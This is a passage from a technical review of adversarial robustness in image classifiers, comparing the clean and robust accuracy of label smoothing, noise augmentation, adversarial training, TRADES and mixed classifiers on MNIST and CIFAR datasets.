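| Noise | 0 | 1.0 | 98.17% | Shafahi and colleagues |
| Both | 0.2 | 0.5 | 99.20% | Shafahi and colleagues |
| Adversarial training | – | – | 98.8% | Shafahi and colleagues |

In the first two rows, smoothing raised the number of errors on the 10,000 test images from 27 to 89, although the accuracies look close. Shafahi and colleagues list no ordinary network for comparison, but they used the same architecture as Mądry and colleagues, whose ordinary network scored 99.2%. Smoothing did not lower accuracy relative to that baseline. Shafahi and colleagues also list two networks with apparently identical settings, noise of $\sigma = 0.3$ and no smoothing, that scored 99.07% and 99.42%. Differences of a few tenths of a point may therefore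 come from variation between training runs, but the drop at $\sigma = 1$ is too large to explain that way.

On CIFAR-10 the differences are larger:

| Study and network | Training | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues, WideResNet-34-10 | Ordinary | 95.44% |
| | Label smoothing, $\alpha = 0.9$ | 94.74% |
| | Adversarial training | 86.83% |
| Summers and Dinneen, ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 87.4% |
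| | Label smoothing | 86.9% |
| | Adversarial training | 75.8% |
| Shafahi and colleagues, WideResNet-28-10 | Smoothing, $\alpha = 0.95$, and noise, $\sigma = 20/255$ | 92.88% |
| | The same with $\sigma = 30/255$ | 90.70% |
| | The same with $\sigma = 40/255$ | 87.81% |
| | Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues' network) | 87.25% |

The half-point loss that Summers and Dinneen measured is about the size of the sampling error on 10,000 images. Their baseline is also low. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which collects published accuracies of ordinary networks for comparison with robust ones, lists 93.0% for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Comparing a method with a network that is less accurate than it could be can understate the accuracy the method loses.

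Shafahi and colleagues again give no baseline from ordinary training. Published figures for an ordinarily trained WideResNet-28-10 are 94.8% on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, and 96.0% in Bunzel's collection. Compared with these figures, label smoothing with noise lowered clean accuracy by roughly two to three percentage points at $\sigma = 20/255$, four to five at 30/255, and seven to eight at 40/255. At the highest noise level, the network was barely more accurate on clean images than the adversarially trained one.

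Nearly all of this loss in clean accuracy comes from the noise. Lowering $\alpha$ from 0.95 to 0.2 and halving the number of training updates made little difference, giving accuracies of 92.94%, 91.08% and 87.97% in the three cases. Replacing label smoothing with logit squeezing also made little difference, giving 92.68% at $\sigma = 20/255$ and 90.49% at $\sigma = 30/255$.

The results for label smoothing are less consistent on CIFAR-100, and on SVHN it cost nothing:

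| Dataset | Study | Ordinary | Label smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Fu and colleagues | 81.10% | 80.50% | – |
| CIFAR-100 | Summers and Dinneen | 59.1% | 55.0% | 50.2% |
| SVHN | Summers and Dinneen | 96.7% | 97.0% | 85.3% |

Summers and Dinneen's four-point drop in clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 is hard to interpret because their ordinary network scored almost 14 points below the 72.9% that Bunzel reports for a similar 18-layer network. Noise seems to reduce accuracy far more on this dataset. Shafahi and colleagues' best network with logit squeezing and $\sigma = 20/255$ reached 70.2%, about ten points below the published 80.75% for its architecture. Their adversarially trained network reached 67.9%.

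Few measurements exist for Fashion-MNIST. None of these three studies used it, so they don't show how much label smoothing lowers clean accuracy there. The closest figures for noise come from Jeong and colleagues' voting classifiers, which lost about seven points of clean accuracy on Fashion-MNIST when $\sigma$ rose from 0.5 to 1, compared with three on MNIST. The two datasets share an image format, so the format alone does not determine how much noise a classifier can tolerate.

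### Why the same noise costs more on photographs

Noise does the most damage when the details that separate the classes are faint. Suppose two classes differ only in $m$ pixels, by a contrast of $c$ in each. The best possible detector combines all $m$ pixels and still misjudges a noisy image with probability

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{c\sqrt{m}}{2\sigma}\right)$$

In a handwritten digit, the deciding detail might be a stroke of 16 pixels that are either black or white, so $c = 1$. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the detector misclassifies about 3 noisy copies in 100,000. In a photograph, the detail might be a patch of fur or an edge, also 16 pixels in size but with a contrast of only 0.1. The detector misclassifies 5% of copies at $\sigma = 0.12$ and 34% at $\sigma = 0.5$.

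A network that trains on noisy copies of images gains little from learning faint detail, so it relies on coarser cues such as overall shape and colour. It then fails to use the faint detail in clean images, where that detail is visible. On MNIST, a network can instead suppress most moderate noise by rounding each pixel towards black or white, but doing this to a photograph would destroy its detail.

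Training accuracies suggest a second difference between MNIST and CIFAR-10. On MNIST at $\sigma = 1$, Shafahi and colleagues' network classified 98.7% of the training images correctly, only slightly more than the 98.2% of test images, so the noise limited what it could fit. On CIFAR-10 at $\sigma = 40/255$, the figures were 98.9% and 87.8%, so the network failed to generalise, much as Ford and colleagues saw. More training images might therefore reduce the drop in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but would do little for MNIST.

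### Theories of the trade-off

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy far more than label smoothing does, and theorists disagree about whether every robust classifier must lose accuracy this way. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) presents a model in which every robust classifier must. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. One strong feature equals $y$ with probability 0.95 and $-y$ otherwise. There are also $d$ weak features, each normally distributed with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta = 3/\sqrt{d}$ is tiny when $d$ is large.

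Each weak feature is nearly useless alone, but their average gives the right answer 99.9% of the time. An attacker who may shift every feature by $2\eta$ can reverse all the weak means at once, which reduces that accuracy to 0.1%. The strong feature is too large to reverse, so a classifier that uses only this feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack. The model allows no way to have both. If the strong feature is right with probability $p$, any classifier with clean accuracy $1 - \delta$ has robust accuracy of at most

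$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p = 0.95$, a clean accuracy of 99% limits robust accuracy to 19%.

Noise augmentation does not solve the problem in this model. The best classifier for noisy data adds up the evidence from all the features as log-odds. On a typical clean input, the weak features together contribute $18/(1+\sigma^2)$, which is 18 without noise and 9 at $\sigma = 1$. The strong feature contributes about 2.9 without noise and 1.7 at $\sigma = 1$. The weak features dominate at every noise level because independent noise largely cancels when the classifier averages many features. The attacker's shifts do not cancel, since they all point the same way. Noise therefore lowers the classifier's confidence without making it switch to the robust feature.

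Label smoothing changes even less. If an input $x$ belongs to class $k$ with probability $P(k \mid x)$, its average smoothed label gives that class

$$(1-\alpha)\,P(k \mid x) + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

Label smoothing does not change the ranking of the classes, so with unlimited data and a network flexible enough to output any probabilities, it would leave every prediction unchanged, on clean and attacked images alike. This holds for any data distribution, not only for the model above. Both the loss of clean accuracy and the gain in robustness from smoothing must come from limited data, limited networks or imperfect training, which may be why they vary so much between studies.

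*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), which introduced TRADES, starts from an identity:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{clean error} + \text{boundary error}$$

The boundary error is the share of images that a network classifies correctly but that lie within the attacker's reach of a decision boundary. TRADES training penalises the two parts separately, and a coefficient sets how much weight the second one gets. Applied to the lowest accuracies that Fu and colleagues measured at 8/255, the identity gives:

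| Training | Clean error | Boundary error (at least) | Robust error (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.6% | 95.4% | 100.0% |
| Label smoothing | 5.3% | 94.6% | 99.9% |
| Adversarial training | 13.2% | 37.7% | 50.9% |
| TRADES | 15.1% | 32.4% | 47.5% |

Label smoothing slightly increased the clean error and barely reduced the boundary error. Robust error equals clean error plus boundary error for every classifier, so this identity doesn't prove that a trade-off is unavoidable. To show that one can be, the TRADES paper constructs an example in which inputs lie on a line and the correct class alternates every $\varepsilon$. A perfectly accurate classifier then has a boundary within reach of every input, so its robust error is 100%, while a classifier that gives the same answer everywhere has clean and robust errors of 50%.

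Noise would make such a task nearly unlearnable. At $\sigma = \varepsilon$, only about 50.5% of the noisy examples would have the correct label, even in the middle of a stripe. A network would lose its accuracy long before it gained robustness from a better-placed boundary.

Real image classes are well separated. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found that the smallest L-infinity distance between training images of different classes was about 0.74 on MNIST and 0.21 on CIFAR-10. Two images need to be only $2\varepsilon$ apart for their attack regions not to overlap, which is 0.6 on MNIST and 0.063 on CIFAR-10 at the usual budgets. A classifier can therefore be both fully accurate and fully robust on these images. They conclude that the trade-off comes from training methods, which either fail to make the network's output change slowly enough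 between classes or generalise poorly when they do.

The argument proves that a good classifier exists but not that anyone can learn it from 50,000 images. The simplest way to use the separation is to give each image the class of its nearest training images. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (Bai, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reports that such classifiers reach only about 35% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Separation also doesn't rule out weak features like those in Tsipras and colleagues' model, and a network may need these features to classify new images, given the data it has.

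Wide separation between classes means that a loss of clean accuracy from label smoothing or noise does not show that the classifier became more robust. If a classifier can be robust without losing accuracy, the accuracy lost when training with noise may simply reflect poor learning from noisy images.

### A small loss for almost no robustness

Label smoothing lowered the clean accuracy of Fu and colleagues' network by 0.7 points, and the network's robust accuracy under the best attack was 0.15%. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 8.6 points and left 49.1% robust accuracy. Smoothing clearly lost more clean accuracy per point of robust accuracy, by a factor of more than 20, although the exact factor means little because 0.15% is only 15 images.

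The same figures show when each network would be the best choice. If an attacker alters a share $q$ of the images, overall accuracy is

$$(1-q) \times \text{clean accuracy} + q \times \text{robust accuracy}$$

The ordinary network does best when the attacker alters a share $q$ of the images below about 15%, and the adversarially trained network does best above that. The smoothed network does better than the ordinary one only when $q$ exceeds 82%, where the adversarially trained network does much better than both.

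A weaker attacker could change the result. Under the attacks that Summers and Dinneen transferred from an ordinary network, the smoothed network was only three points less accurate than the adversarially trained one. It was 11 points more accurate on clean images, so it would be more accurate overall unless the attacker altered more than 78% of the images. In Fu and colleagues' transfer tests, the smoothed network did far worse, and the adversarially trained network would be more accurate overall once the attacker altered more than about 9%. The case for label smoothing as a partial defence therefore depends on the attacker having limited access and on a result that differs greatly between studies.

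For smoothing combined with noise, we can't yet weigh the loss of clean accuracy against the gain in robustness, because no published test seems to have used strong enough attacks. If the robust accuracy of Shafahi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks stayed around 40% under stronger attacks, their higher clean accuracy would make them an attractive alternative to adversarial training. If it fell sharply, as it did for squeezed networks on MNIST, the noise would have lowered clean accuracy by two to eight points for very little gain in robustness.

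Adding regularisers to adversarial training can also lower clean accuracy by more than it raises robust accuracy. When Summers and Dinneen added mild label smoothing, blended training images and penalties on the logits, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 75.8% to 68.5%. Accuracy rose by 5.7 points under 20-step PGD, but by only 2.5 points under the gradient-free attack SPSA.

### The best current CIFAR-10 networks

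The comparison with Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network, on which Shafahi and colleagues based their claim, is now far too easy. These are some of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, as of April 2026:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| The same architecture with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 73.10% |
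| MixedNUTS (mixed classifier) | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| Adaptive smoothing (mixed classifier) | 95.23% | 68.06% |
| WideResNet-34-20, no additional images | 86.10% | 58.09% |
| Mądry and colleagues' network | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks | 93.79% | 0.26% |
| Ordinary WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.0% |

"Best known" means the lowest accuracy that any recorded attack has produced. It usually equals the AutoAttack figure, but not for MeanSparse, which filters the network's internal features after training. MeanSparse's 75.28% under AutoAttack would have ranked it first, but an adapted attack produced a lower accuracy.

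The leading network is about one point less accurate on clean images than Fu and colleagues' smoothed network, but its robust accuracy is almost 74%, compared with 0.15% for theirs. Adversarial training doesn't account for all of this difference, because the leading network is much larger and was also trained on 300 million generated images. The best network trained only on the standard images has 86.1% clean and 58.1% robust accuracy. It is the fairer comparison for label smoothing, and its clean accuracy is around nine points lower than the smoothed network's.

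Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks perform almost the same as the smoothed network, with high clean accuracy and robust accuracy close to zero. Judged by clean accuracy alone, they might seem to be one of the best defences in the table.

Bunzel compared 96 of the leaderboard's 98 robust CIFAR-10 entries with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture and found that the robust networks' clean accuracy was 7.6 points lower on average. On CIFAR-100 the average loss was 17.5 points, or 14.0 for the ten networks that could be compared with a published result for an ordinary network of exactly the same architecture. Under a weaker threat, an L2 budget of 0.5, the average loss on CIFAR-10 was 3.5 points.

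The ten most robust CIFAR-10 entries average 93.7% accuracy on clean images, compared with 87.5% for all 98, so higher robustness does not come with lower clean accuracy across these networks. Size and data explain much of this. A WideResNet-28-10 trained adversarially with 20 million synthetic images has 92.4% clean and 67.3% robust accuracy, and its clean accuracy is only two to four points below that of an ordinary network of the same design. The loss of clean accuracy has shrunk as training has improved, which fits Yang and colleagues' view better than a fixed trade-off. A small unavoidable loss may remain, and ordinary networks can also benefit from more data. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 result in Bunzel's collection is 99.5%.

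### Mixing a standard and a robust classifier

The two mixed classifiers in the table have the highest clean accuracy of any entry, including the ordinary network. Adaptive smoothing, the method of Bai and colleagues, is unrelated to label smoothing despite its name. It runs an accurate but fragile network $g$ and a robust network $h$ on the same image and averages their probabilities:

$$p_i = (1-w)\,p_i^{\,g} + w\,p_i^{\,h}$$

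An attack can make $g$ put all its probability on one wrong class, which gives that class a lead of at most $1-w$. If $h$ still prefers the correct class by a margin of $\mu$, it contributes a lead of at least $w\mu$ in the other direction. The correct class therefore wins whenever

$$\mu \ge \frac{1-w}{w}$$

This requires $w$ to be at least one half. It makes no assumption about $g$, so an attacker gains nothing by breaking $g$ more thoroughly.

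The method improves the trade-off because robust networks tend to make more confident predictions when they are right than when they are wrong. Bai and colleagues measured the gap between the two highest probabilities for a standard and a robust ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The robust network's gap averaged 0.77 on attacked images it classified correctly and 0.43 on clean images it misclassified. The standard network's gap averaged 0.98 on clean images it classified correctly. On these averages, if the robust network has a weight between about 0.56 and 0.69, the combined prediction follows the robust network under attack and the standard network on clean images that the robust network misclassifies.

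Some robustness is still lost because some images have small margins, which the averages don't show. Bai and colleagues mixed two networks trained with TRADES, one with no weight on the robustness penalty and one with a high weight. The mixture had a clean accuracy of roughly 92.5% and an accuracy of about 50% under 20-step PGD. That robust accuracy was well above what separate TRADES networks trained with intermediate penalty weights reached at the same clean accuracy. Changing the mixing weight $w$ also requires no new training.

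Adaptive smoothing chooses a separate $w$ for each image. A third network takes the internal features of the other two as input and sets $w$ high when the image appears to have been attacked. In principle, this could combine the clean accuracy of $g$ with the robust accuracy of $h$. Bai and colleagues prove that some rule for choosing $w$ achieves this if the attack regions of different classes do not overlap, the same condition that Yang and colleagues checked. But the rule in the proof uses the correct label to choose between $g$ and $h$, so it doesn't show how to learn one.

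The third network is also a new target, since an attacker can try to make it rely on $g$. Earlier detectors of adversarial images failed against attacks that targeted the detector and the classifier together, so Bai and colleagues included such attacks in training. They found that the mixture resisted the kinds of attack used in training, but its resistance to other kinds is less certain.

On CIFAR-10, RobustBench lists a single WideResNet-70-16, adversarially trained with 50 million synthetic images, at 93.25% clean and 70.69% robust accuracy. Adaptive smoothing uses a robust network with the same architecture and number of synthetic images, and scores 2.0 points higher on clean images and 2.6 lower under attack. The trade-off is better on CIFAR-100, where Bai and colleagues report 85.2% clean accuracy and 38.7% under AutoAttack, compared with 75.2% and 42.7% for the leading single network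 on RobustBench. However, adaptive smoothing has to run three networks on every image.

Strong label smoothing would interfere with this method. If the robust network's output matches its smoothed labels, the margin $\mu$ is $1-\alpha$, so the guarantee requires

$$w \ge \frac{1}{2-\alpha}$$

The robust network needs a weight of at least 0.53 at $\alpha = 0.1$, which leaves the standard network plenty of influence. At $\alpha = 0.9$ the required weight rises to 0.91, so the standard network can correct very few mistakes. Scaling up the robust network's logits before mixing would restore its confidence without changing its predictions.
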